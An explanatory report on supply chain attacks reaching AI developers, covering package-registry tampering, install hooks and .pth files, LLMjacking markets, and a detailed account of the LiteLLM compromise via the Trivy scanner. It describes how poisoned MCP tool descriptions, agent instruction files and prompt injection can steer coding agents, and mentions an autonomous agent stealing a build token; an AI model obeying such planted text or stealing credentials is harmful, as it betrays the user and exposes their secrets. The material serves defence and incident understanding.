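# Supply Chain Attacks on AI Developers and the Added Risk of Agents That Control the Computer

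## What is a software supply chain attack, and which AI tools are part of the chain?

A software supply chain attack reaches its victims through software or a service they already trust. The attacker alters a program, and people who install or update it then install the altered version on their own machines. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* uses "supply chain" to mean the whole process of producing and consuming software. SLSA is a specification for protecting that process against tampering.

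CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses a narrower definition. *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* defines the attack as one in which an intruder enters a software vendor's network and corrupts a product, or a later patch or hotfix, before the vendor ships it. That definition fits companies that sell finished products. But AI developers mostly work with open-source packages, which volunteers and companies publish in public registries, and an attacker can often compromise those packages without entering any vendor's network.

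### The path of a package

For example, the person responsible for a small Python image-resizing library, called its maintainer, keeps the source code in a repository on GitHub, where programmers store code and propose changes to one another's projects. To release a new version, the maintainer starts an automated process called a CI/CD workflow. It copies the source code onto a build machine, downloads the tools it needs, runs the tests, packs the result into an archive and uploads the archive to a package registry, a public store from which developers download code. The main registry is PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript.

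Somewhere else, a developer types an install command with the library's name. The package manager on that developer's machine looks up the name, picks a version and downloads it. It then does the same for every package the library needs, and for the packages those need in turn. A package installed only because another package needs it is a transitive dependency. One command can install hundreds of them.

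An archive can be compromised before it reaches the registry. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* distinguishes two safeguards at this stage. Source integrity means that the code in the repository is what its producer intended, and build integrity means that the archive was built from that code with the producer's own build recipe. The backdoor in xz-utils, a set of compression tools, shows how source integrity can fail. The malicious code was in a binary archive file, and PyPI's security staff later remarked that neither people nor tools could easily review it.

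An attacker can release a malicious version under a trusted name by taking over the maintainer's account. GitHub, which owns npm, reports that attacks often begin with phishing messages to maintainers. Since June 2026, npm has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, to give the rightful owner time to recover the account.

Attackers can also get in through a project's build workflow. Some projects start a workflow whenever a stranger proposes a change, and a badly configured workflow will run the stranger's code on the project's build machine. That run often has few permissions, but workflows can share a cache, which stores files to avoid repeating work. An attacker can plant a file in the cache, and the release workflow, which holds the publishing credentials, may later load it. In June 2026, GitHub changed its defaults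 to make both steps harder. Its standard component for fetching code no longer fetches untrusted code in the commonly exploited situations, and less trusted workflows have restricted access to the shared cache.

An attacker can also steal a publishing token, a secret that lets its holder release new versions of a package. For automation, npm has offered tokens that skip two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity at login. Until the summer of 2026, an attacker with a leaked token of this kind could also take over the account, create new tokens and add a maintainer, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). GitHub has now withdrawn those powers and aims to withdraw direct publishing in January 2027. It encourages projects to use trusted publishing, in which a named build workflow receives a short-lived credential for each release and nobody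 stores a token.

Attackers don't need to steal anything to exploit package names. They can register a name one letter away from that of a popular package, or a name that an organisation uses only in its private store, and wait for someone to mistype the name or for a tool to look it up in the wrong place. Language models also sometimes write code that refers to packages that do not exist, and anyone can register those names.

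Finally, updates can carry an attack to people who installed a safe version long ago. Many projects accept any newer compatible version of their dependencies, and many editor add-ons update automatically, so users can receive a malicious release without deciding to install it. According to GitHub, attackers rely on speed to get the release into as many projects as possible before anyone notices. The malicious code then searches each machine it reaches for credentials, which the attackers use to publish more infected packages. GitHub describes a year of such campaigns, in which malware spread quickly to hundreds of open-source projects.

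### When a package runs its code

Installing a package often runs code as well as copying files. An install hook is code that runs automatically while the package manager installs a package. npm recognises several, including "preinstall", "install" and "postinstall". Hooks have legitimate uses, such as compiling the parts of a package written in C for the user's processor. They appeal to attackers because the code runs immediately, even if the developer deletes the package a minute later without ever using it.

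For years npm ran these hooks by default. Since npm 12, which became generally available in July 2026, it runs a dependency's hooks only if the project has explicitly allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). GitHub also had to close other routes. A package could trigger a build without declaring any hook by including a certain build file. A dependency that npm fetched from a Git repository could carry a settings file that replaced the Git program itself. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that this worked even for users who had switched hooks off. The new default does not protect anyone on an older npm, and approved hooks still run.

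Another Python mechanism, the .pth file, matters for several attacks on AI software. It is a small text file in the folder where Python keeps installed packages, and it normally lists more folders where Python should look for code. For backward compatibility, Python also executes any line in the file that starts with "import". According to the documentation of Python's *site*, the module that handles these files, this happens at every normal start of Python, whether or not the program uses the package. A malicious package that includes a .pth file therefore needs no install hook, because the next program to use the same Python installation will run the package's code. Warsaw (2026) noted in *PEP 829*, a formal proposal to change the language, that recent supply chain attacks had used this route.

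Python 3.15, which Python's release notes date to 9 October 2026, introduces a replacement for the old import lines called the .start file, which names a function for Python to call at startup. Version 3.15 still runs the old lines unless a matching .start file exists, and version 3.18 will be the first to ignore them altogether. An attacker can still name a malicious function in a .start file. The Python Steering Council, which governs the language, said in the *PEP 829* discussion thread that the threat of a malicious package running code at startup is unchanged, but that a reviewer can read which function will run instead of having to decipher an arbitrary line of code.

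A malicious package can also run its code when a program imports it, so blocking install hooks removes only the earliest opportunity for an attack.

Whenever the code runs, it normally has all the rights of the person who started it. A desktop operating system decides whether a program may open a file mainly by checking which user account the program runs under. When a developer starts a package manager and it starts a hook, the hook can open whatever the developer can open without an administrator's password, including the SSH keys that log in to other machines, the cloud passwords in configuration files, and the source code of every project on the disk. Phones are stricter and keep each app separate, macOS requires consent for some folders, and a developer can run risky software in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files. But an install command run in an ordinary terminal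 has few of these protections.

The reach of a compromised component is everything it can read, change or act on. On a laptop, a compromised package can reach roughly whatever the laptop's user can. On a build machine, its reach may include the credentials for the project's next release.

### Early cases, 2022 to 2024

These mechanisms affected AI developers well before coding agents were common. One case, in December 2022, involved PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. Its experimental daily builds, called "nightly" builds, depended on a package named torchtriton, which the project kept in its own package index. Someone uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. According to PyTorch's statement of 31 December 2022, the installer gave PyPI precedence, so people who installed the Linux nightly build through pip, Python's package manager, between 25 and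 30 December automatically got the impostor as a dependency.

The malicious program ran when the package was imported, not when it was installed, and PyTorch noted that its library did not import the package by default. When the program ran, it collected the environment variables, the contents of the SSH folder and up to 1,000 smaller files from the user's home folder, then sent them out disguised as encrypted requests to look up internet addresses. Users of the stable version were not affected. Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the uploader later claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data, though people whose SSH keys were taken could not check this. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to hold the new name.

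Two years later, in December 2024, an attacker put malicious code into four releases of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for recognising objects in images. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes two rounds. In the first, the attacker tampered with the build cache, and the project's own workflow then packaged and published the malicious code. In the second, the attacker published with an old PyPI token the project had never revoked, possibly left over from before it adopted trusted publishing. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) reported for the security company HiddenLayer, in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, that the malicious code mined cryptocurrency on victims' machines and that the bad versions stayed available for more than 12 hours.

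The Ultralytics attack was also an early test of provenance attestations, which are signed statements of the source and build process that produced a package. The first round of malicious releases came through the genuine workflow, so the attestations correctly named that workflow as their origin. This helped investigators narrow the search but did not protect anyone who installed the packages. The second round had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository, which together revealed the attack.

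Model files were another hazard. For years, developers commonly saved trained models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calls to almost any function on the machine. Loading a stranger's model could therefore run the stranger's code with the same rights as any other program, even though the user thought of the file as a large table of numbers. Python's manual warns against loading pickle data from untrusted sources. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the numbers and a description of them. Since version 2.6, released in early 2025, PyTorch has by default blocked the rebuilding of arbitrary objects when it loads a model, but older files and older code are still in circulation.

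### What AI development adds to the chain

Developers who build with language models now install several types of component that barely existed in 2022. Some are ordinary packages that handle unusually valuable secrets. For example, a model gateway is a program that receives all of an application's model requests and forwards each one to the right model provider, using that provider's access key. Attackers used a stolen token to compromise one such gateway, the Python package LiteLLM.

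Other AI tools act on their own. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system built on a language model that takes in its surroundings, keeps track of a task over many steps, makes and carries out plans, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, are AI agents that read and edit files and run commands to complete programming tasks. When told to fix a failing test, Claude Code can read the relevant files, change a line and rerun the test, repeating the process until the test passes. It can also install a new package if the fix requires one.

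Many people use such an agent inside their code editor through an extension, an add-on that the editor downloads from a marketplace. An extension might, for instance, show the agent's proposed changes next to the code. Extensions in a common editor such as Visual Studio Code can generally do what the editor can, including reading files and starting programs. Attackers have already circulated a backdoored Claude Code extension.

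An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A typical server lets an agent read a project's repository on GitHub. In the architecture described in *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), the application that contains the model is the host, and a client inside it maintains the connection to each server. When the client connects, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a description in plain English, and the model uses those descriptions to decide which tool to call. The protocol does not check the descriptions, so someone who can edit one can change what the agent does without changing any executable code. Shen and colleagues regard this as a class of attack with no direct equivalent in older software. They are right about the descriptions, but a server that runs on the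 developer's machine is also an ordinary program, often from npm or PyPI, and carries the same risks as any other package.

Skills and instruction files are two more components that consist mainly of text. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a type of task, such as turning a report into slides in a company's house style. An instruction file is a text file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent reads automatically and follows. It might tell the agent to run the tests before every commit. The file can arrive with a copied repository, without the developer separately installing it, and a scanner that looks for malicious code may miss harmful instructions written in English. A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user.

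### Commands, screens and OS-level control

Agents also differ in how they operate a computer. A coding agent mostly works through the shell, a program that runs typed commands, and reads the text that comes back. A computer-use agent receives an image of the screen, decides where to click or what to type, and looks at the next image to see what happened. This lets it work in programs that have no shell commands, such as an accounting package or a webmail page where the user is already signed in.

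Computer-use agents and coding agents overlap a good deal. A computer-use agent can open a terminal and type commands, while a coding agent can use commands to start a browser or control some desktop applications. The security risk depends on an agent's OS-level control, which is its ability to act across files, commands and applications with the rights of the signed-in user. The extent of this control depends on the account the agent runs under, the approvals it must wait for and how well it is isolated from other systems and data. A computer-use agent on an empty virtual machine with no saved logins can do less damage than a coding agent in the terminal that a developer uses every day.

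## Why do attackers target people who build with AI?

Most recorded attacks targeted software developers in general and reached people who build with AI because they install the same packages. Newer malware, however, searches for the keys and settings files of AI tools by name, and criminals now buy and sell access to language models. There is good evidence that attackers want what AI developers have, but weaker evidence that they choose AI developers as victims.

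A developer's workstation usually holds source code, cloud credentials, signed-in sessions and connections to the systems that build and deploy software, according to the software consultancy Thoughtworks. Developers who build with AI also have keys to paid language models and, often, a cloud account that can rent expensive processors.

Shai-Hulud is a family of malware that spreads itself between npm packages and sends the credentials it finds to GitHub repositories. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, analysed the data stolen in a November 2025 wave. The data came from 6,943 machines and contained 294,842 copies of secrets, meaning passwords, keys and tokens. There were 33,185 distinct secrets, each appearing about nine times on average. About 59% of the machines were build machines rather than personal computers.

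### What stolen model access is worth

A model API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request so that the model provider knows whom to bill. The bill depends on the number of tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that many providers set no limit on an account's usage and total it up at the end of the billing period. A thief can therefore run up a large bill before the owner notices.

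Researchers call this LLMjacking. The security company Sysdig coined the name in May 2024 and estimated that an attack could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*. Google's threat researchers now describe charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and total bills of up to $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

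The same researchers found that some groups break into companies, while others run services that pool the stolen access and resell it to subscribers. One service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for an unlimited plan, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. A supplier to Jet Night used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. The owner of a stolen key can lose far more than the thief gains, since Jet Night would have to sell more than 16,000 monthly plans to take in that much.

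*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes resellers who offer 70% to 90% off standard prices, some of them by using free credits rather than stolen keys. One service, Poison Claude, collected the $100 bonuses that Amazon's cloud business gives out and had nearly 900 active users. Google's researchers argue that Jet Night's price is so low that it can only make a profit with stolen keys, but free credits could produce a similar discount. The supplier with the stolen keys is therefore better evidence of theft than the low price.

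Prices for whole accounts are rising too. The average price of an AI account on underground forums more than doubled in 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), a Polish report on a Google briefing. Criminals pay little for a personal account and considerably more for a company's.

These figures need some caution because they come mostly from companies that sell protection, and they describe the worst cases. Okta, which makes login software and employs Kirk, lists three recent losses of $25,000, $600,000 and nearly $1 million. Unit 42 and Google each describe a loss of nearly $1 million, and some of the losses of that size may be the same incident.

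It is also unclear how much of the stolen access comes from malicious packages. Unit 42 warns that credentials from Shai-Hulud could supply the resellers for years, but it documents no case of this. Google's researchers found that thieves most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, and also saw them collect keys that developers had left in public repositories. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a shop whose operators got access to more than 30 AI providers from poorly protected AI servers and sold it at 40% to 60% off.

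Stolen AI credentials also come from infostealers, ordinary malware that copies saved logins and often hides in pirated games. In data from 5,871 infected machines, Okta found login tokens for Anthropic's services on 404 (about 7%), but only 24 AI keys that still worked. Few of those machines probably belonged to developers, who are much more likely than other people to keep an API key in a file. That gives thieves a reason to prefer developers, but nobody has traced a large resale operation back to a package attack.

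### Cloud accounts, code, wallets and publishing rights

A cloud credential can be worth more than a model key because its holder may be able to create new keys, switch on new services and rent graphics processors by the hour. Thieves have long used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from May 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The attacker had a long-term key to a company's cloud account, but the account could not yet use the AI models. The attacker obtained wider permissions, completed the sign-up steps for the models in the administrator's console, and then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed the traffic. A company can therefore suffer LLMjacking even if it has never set up model access on that account.

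Source code is harder to sell, since a thief must find someone who wants that particular code or threaten its owner with publication. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are hard to sell for the same reason, and a large model's weights take up so much space that copying them out unnoticed is slow. Weights also tend to be kept in cloud storage, so it is more practical to steal the credentials for that storage from a laptop.

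Many thieves pass the credentials to other criminals. Google reports that a group it calls UNC6780 used compromised packages to steal credentials, then either sold them directly or worked with ransomware and extortion gangs. Thieves who steal cryptocurrency don't need buyers or partners, because anyone who gets the secret key to a wallet can transfer the money at once, and the victim usually can't reverse the payment.

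Stolen publishing credentials let attackers infect more packages, so The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) argues that these credentials deserve special attention. In August 2026, attackers took over the GitHub account of the main maintainer of keyv, a small data-storage library, and used the account to release a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) counted more than 1,300 compromised package versions, from packages with a combined two billion downloads a month.

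### Habits that make entry easier

AI developers often store keys carelessly. GitGuardian's annual report, published in March 2026, found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in code added to public GitHub repositories during 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Part of that increase reflects the growth of GitHub itself, where the number of public commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 43%. Leaked secrets of every kind rose by 34%, to 28.65 million, so total leaks per commit fell slightly, but AI leaks per commit rose. Leaks grew fastest for supporting services, such as the databases that AI applications search, at five times the rate for the main model providers.

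MCP servers have the same problem. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them still worked when it checked. It partly blames popular setup guides, which often have users paste an API key straight into the configuration file.

These numbers show how people store keys, but they do not measure supply chain attacks, because attackers can collect a secret from a public repository without a malicious package. A developer who follows such a guide and never publishes the file still has a readable key in a predictable place on the disk, where any malicious program can look for it. Many stolen keys also keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026.

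Coding agents may add to the leaks. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian points out that people still decide what to accept and publish. People may also use Claude Code more for projects that need many keys, which would raise the rate whatever tool they used.

Fast-changing dependencies give attackers another opening because many projects accept any newer compatible version. In June 2026, attackers exploited this against Mastra, a framework for building AI agents (SecurityWeek, *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack*). According to Microsoft (2026), they first published a harmless copy of a popular date library under a similar name, as version 1.11.21. Eighteen hours later, they released version 1.11.22 with a malicious install hook. Within another 20 minutes, they used a hijacked maintainer's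 account to publish new versions of more than 140 Mastra packages that asked for version 1.11.21 or any later compatible one. A reviewer who looked up 1.11.21 would have found clean code, while the package manager installed 1.11.22. Together, the Mastra packages normally had about eight million downloads a week.

Some AI tools can download and run code without a separate install command. Many people start an MCP server through a launcher such as npx, which can fetch a package from npm and run it in one step. If the configuration specifies the latest version, a malicious release can run the next time the agent starts. The number of people who run servers this way is unknown.

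Newcomers and new products make careful review less likely. GitGuardian found that 54% of the people who published code on GitHub in 2025 did so for the first time that year. Many of them presumably install add-ons because tutorials recommend them. Even experienced developers have little track record to check when an extension or MCP server came out last month. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says some organisations now let agents install dependencies with little human review.

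### What the malware looks for

The malware's code is the most direct evidence of what attackers want. GitGuardian (2026) found that the Shai-Hulud variant from the keyv attack searched 469 file locations for secrets. An earlier version, whose source code its makers published in May 2026, searched 189. The new locations included the settings of AI agents such as Cursor, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenClaw, along with build systems, cloud providers and cryptocurrency wallets.

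Targeting these agents was deliberate, because someone had to find out where each one keeps its credentials and add the location to the list. The change was smaller than the jump to 469 suggests, though. Most of the additions for Windows and macOS brought those lists closer to the existing Linux list, and much of the change on Linux came from searching every user's files instead of only the current user's folder. AI agents were one of four groups of software that GitGuardian singled out among the additions.

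Another campaign, which the security company Aikido named wfx-loot, began on 10 November 2026. The attacker used 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts to open harmless-looking proposals in 61,764 repositories, which tested whether each account could change the code there. Where it could, the attacker planted a script in the project's automated workflows and removed it within about a minute. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that the script ran and sent out credentials in at least 1,835 repositories.

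The script collected tokens for OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos*. It also collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and developers' command histories. The cloud credentials seem to have mattered most, since the script then used what it had stolen to log in to the three big cloud providers, created long-lived Amazon keys, and changed settings so that the attacker could return after the victim had replaced every stolen password.

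JFrog's *IronWorm* reports that another worm carried long lists of the names under which programs store cloud and AI credentials. Security Boulevard's *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* describes 33 malicious npm packages as aimed at the credentials of cloud, AI and cryptocurrency developers.

However, the list of places that malware searches is weak evidence of whom the attacker is targeting. Adding another location takes almost no effort, and The Hacker News notes that attackers can take whatever is available and work out later what each credential gives access to. The same malware would search for Anthropic keys on the computer of someone who builds online shops.

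### Criminal groups and North Korea

The criminal groups behind these campaigns mostly want credentials they can use or sell. TeamPCP, which compromised LiteLLM, is one of these groups. TeamPCP also published the source code of the newer Shai-Hulud malware, so a Shai-Hulud infection no longer points to any one group.

North Korea's hackers steal for the state and have mostly targeted cryptocurrency. On 29 July 2026, Amazon linked four npm compromises, with medium confidence, to a single North Korean group that Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* bases the link on shared code, methods and servers.

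The first of the four was a small attack in March 2025 on a package named typo-crypto, which Amazon considers a rehearsal. In September 2025 the group compromised debug and chalk, two small tools that many JavaScript programs include. In March 2026 it compromised axios, a library for sending web requests that has more than 100 million downloads a week. In the last three cases the attackers deceived a trusted maintainer to gain access, then published a malicious update. According to Google, the axios update added a malicious dependency.

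Amazon thinks the group chose these packages because compromising a few very popular ones gives access to thousands of companies at once. Nothing in its account suggests that the group was interested in AI developers, but many AI developers must have been exposed, since AI applications use basic components like debug, chalk and axios as much as other applications do. Amazon cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that the debug and chalk attack affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

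The Mastra attack came three months after the axios attack, and Microsoft attributes it with high confidence to the same group. Unlike axios, Mastra is made for AI developers. The malware checked browsers for 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions and copied the browsing history and a list of installed programs. Microsoft does not mention model API keys in its description of this automated collection. The malware also let its operators run further commands, so they could have taken AI keys later from machines that interested them. But the group seems to have treated Mastra's users mainly as people who might own cryptocurrency or work for firms that hold it.

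### Chosen or merely exposed?

An AI project can be caught up in a campaign that wasn't aimed at it, as a near miss in September 2025 showed. Attackers altered the build workflows of many GitHub projects to steal their publishing tokens. One of these projects was FastUUID, a small package that LiteLLM depends on, so a malicious release could have reached LiteLLM's users. The attackers released nothing in three days. GitGuardian concluded that FastUUID was not their main target, since the same hijacked account had made identical changes to at least five other public repositories and an estimated ten private ones. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) also describes a wide variety of victims and reports no sign that the attackers had used the stolen tokens on PyPI.

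The later campaigns were just as broad. The security company Deepwatch lists the August worm's targets as all industries. The accounts hijacked in wfx-loot had access to projects of the US General Services Administration, a French government programme and the file-sharing company Nextcloud, according to Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*. One of the few packages that carried the wfx-loot script to a public registry was neuronai-studio, whose name suggests an AI tool. This happened because the project's own automation published the altered code. Aikido believes the attacker mainly wanted the secrets in build systems.

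There are no good yearly counts that could show whether AI packages are taking a growing share of the attacks. Amazon's researchers report that supply chain attacks have become more numerous and more sophisticated since the xz-utils backdoor of 2024, but they give no figures. Any count would also depend heavily on what is counted. The August worm could count as one attack on one maintainer or as more than 1,300 malicious releases.

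Attacks on AI software itself are better evidence that attackers target AI developers deliberately. Whoever poisoned more than 140 Mastra packages knew that AI developers would install them, but could just as easily have chosen them because a maintainer's account was easy to hijack. Google's investigators also saw UNC6780 try to move from compromised AI software into its victims' wider networks. The group could use an AI tool to get into the company that ran it, whether or not it was interested in the company's AI work.

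## How did a stolen token lead from a security scanner to LiteLLM?

TeamPCP, a group that Google tracks as UNC6780, published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway on 24 March 2026. It reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source scanner that many projects run during builds to check for known vulnerabilities. The group added credential-stealing code to Trivy and collected secrets from the build machines that ran it. By most accounts, those secrets included LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token.

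### The first theft and the poisoned scanner

Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, had a badly configured GitHub workflow that ran code from strangers' proposed changes. In late February, someone exploited it to steal a privileged GitHub token. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes this theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw, not to TeamPCP. According to the security company ARMO, the same campaign targeted seven repositories, including some from Microsoft and Datadog, and compromised five of them. It is unclear how the access passed to TeamPCP.

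Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. The replacement took a few days, according to Aqua's advisory on GCVE, a vulnerability database, and an attacker with a token that still worked could have copied the new secrets during that time. For example, if a project replaces its publishing token on Monday and its GitHub token on Wednesday, a thief with the old GitHub token may be able to start a build on Tuesday that reads the new publishing token. Aqua Security (2026) later acknowledged that the attacker had kept some access through credentials that were still valid.

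At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, TeamPCP used that access to tamper with two small components that many projects use to run Trivy in GitHub workflows. These projects choose a version of each component by its tag, a label that points to one saved state of the code, and anyone with sufficient rights can point a tag at different code. TeamPCP pointed 76 of the 77 tags on one component and all seven on the other at malicious code, so a project could run that code in its next build without any change to its own files.

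The remaining tag, 0.35.0, was safe because on 4 March Aqua had turned on a GitHub feature that prevents changes to new releases. Projects that identified the components by a hash, a fingerprint computed from the code, were also protected if they had chosen a safe version.

Four minutes after moving the tags, TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* explains that the attackers changed the build workflow so that a fake version of the component that fetches source code inserted files containing a backdoor during the build. This was a failure of build integrity, since the source code in Trivy's repository remained clean. Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs, compiled Trivy from that repository and therefore produced a clean copy.

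The compromised token stopped working at 22:42 that evening, but on 22 March the attackers uploaded two more malicious versions to Docker Hub, a public store for ready-made containers. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that anyone who downloaded the affected versions between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March might have had build secrets, cloud credentials and SSH keys stolen.

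Meanwhile, the group was already using the credentials it had collected. Datadog Security Labs traces the campaign from Trivy through npm, Aqua's internal GitHub and Checkmarx to PyPI. Akamai (2026) reports that the attack pattern from Trivy appeared a few days later in the GitHub components of Checkmarx, which sells tools that scan code for security flaws. According to The Hacker News (2026), Checkmarx has since said that the intruders used credentials from the Trivy attack to access its repositories and publish malicious files.

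### How LiteLLM lost its publishing token

LiteLLM also ran Trivy as part of its security checks. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) describe three weaknesses in their company's build system. All the build steps shared one environment on CircleCI, a commercial build service. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The company also had not pinned Trivy to an exact version, so the build could pick up a newer one automatically.

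As a result, a scanner that only needed to read code could also read the PyPI token. Boost Security found more than 230 secrets that the scanning job could access, including database addresses, cloud keys and API keys for the model providers that LiteLLM supports.

LiteLLM's explanation is plausible but partly unproven. The scanning job installed Trivy from Aqua's package store for Linux. Boost Security sampled the job's logs from 19 to 24 March and found that it had installed version 0.69.3, which was clean. LiteLLM's GitHub workflows didn't use the hijacked Trivy component either. If Trivy was the route, Boost Security thinks a developer or another build job probably downloaded the malicious program directly from GitHub or as a container. LiteLLM hired Mandiant, Google's incident response company, to investigate. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the token's exposure to Trivy,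 but does not identify the machine that leaked it.

Accounts also differ on how the malicious versions reached PyPI. CloudSEK, a security company that later analysed the stolen data, reported that LiteLLM's poisoned build had published them. LiteLLM's investigation suggested that the attacker had bypassed the build system and uploaded them directly. When The Hacker News asked about the discrepancy, CloudSEK replied that the accounts described different stages of one attack. That explains how a token stolen from a build could later be used for an upload, but not whether the build itself published anything. A direct upload seems more likely, because neither malicious version had a matching release on GitHub.

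LiteLLM and PyPI both point to Trivy as the scanner involved, but FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* describes a route through a malicious Checkmarx scanner. The confusion may come from the malware, since version 1.82.7 sent stolen data to a web domain that imitated Checkmarx's name.

### Two versions, 13 minutes apart

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 at 10:52. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 contained the malicious code in the file that runs the gateway server. The code ran only when a program imported that part of the package. A developer who used LiteLLM only to send requests from a script could have installed version 1.82.7 without running the malware.

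Version 1.82.8 contained the same code and added a .pth file, which ran the malware every time Python started, even if nothing imported LiteLLM. The attackers had presumably noticed that the first version would miss most people who used LiteLLM as a library.

The malware usually has to wait for the next Python process after installation, because pip has already started Python when it writes the new .pth file. PyPI and FutureSearch both describe it more loosely as running on installation. The delay matters little to a victim, since the next process often starts within seconds on a build machine, but a download alone does not prove that the malware ran.

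Once it ran, the malware first collected credentials. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) lists SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, command histories, cryptocurrency wallets and the .env files in which developers often keep API keys. The malware also requested temporary credentials from the internal service that cloud providers offer to programs on their machines. It encrypted everything so that only the attackers could read it, then sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. If the transfer failed, the malware could create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the stolen data there, according to SOCRadar.

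In its second stage, the malware tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes can give a container a token for managing the cluster. When the malware found one, it read the secrets stored across the cluster and tried to start a container on every machine. These containers had extensive rights and could reach the machine's own files, which are normally off limits to a container. A single infected container could therefore expose many machines if its token had enough permissions.

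Finally, the malware installed a backdoor on the original machine and on any cluster machine it reached. The backdoor waited five minutes, then checked an address every 50 minutes for a new program to download and run, according to the security company Forcepoint's analysis in SiliconANGLE (2026). Deleting LiteLLM did not remove the backdoor. Even if a victim cleaned the machine, the attackers still had copies of the stolen credentials.

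### The crash at FutureSearch

FutureSearch, which sells AI research agents, was among the first victims. One of its engineers, Callum McMahon, had Cursor open on his Mac. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in coding agent, and his copy was set up to start an MCP server that FutureSearch had mostly stopped using.

At 10:58, six minutes after version 1.82.8 appeared, Cursor tried to reconnect to this server using uvx, a Python launcher similar to npm's npx. The server needed LiteLLM and set no limit on the version, so uvx fetched the newest one. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* shows that LiteLLM was one of 77 packages in that installation.

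One of McMahon's own projects also used LiteLLM, but it was on version 1.70.4 and restricted to versions below 1.77.3. That restriction didn't protect him because his editor started the MCP server in the background, and uvx installed the server and its dependencies in a separate environment. Those dependencies included the malicious version of LiteLLM.

The MCP server brought in the malicious LiteLLM package as a dependency, just as any other Python program might. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* stresses that the attack involved no prompt injection. No language model chose to install LiteLLM. The agent tooling contributed an automatic download that McMahon hadn't asked for and might never have noticed.

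A mistake in the malware exposed it. The .pth file started a second Python process to do the stealing, but that process read the same .pth file as it started and launched a third. The processes multiplied until there were about 11,000 and the Mac froze. McMahon forced it to shut down at 11:09. The malware had begun to install its backdoor two minutes earlier, but the backdoor file was still empty.

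McMahon then asked Claude Code what had happened. It first said, wrongly, that the suspicious commands were a normal way for Claude Code to run Python and that a runaway session was to blame. Later it suggested that a Cursor update had caused the problem. McMahon kept asking, and at 11:40 Claude Code found the malicious file in the folder where uvx stores its downloads. It then downloaded a fresh copy of the package from PyPI inside an isolated container, without running it, and found the same file. McMahon emailed PyPI at 11:58, and FutureSearch published a warning four minutes later. While still cleaning up, he reopened Cursor and set off the malicious package again.

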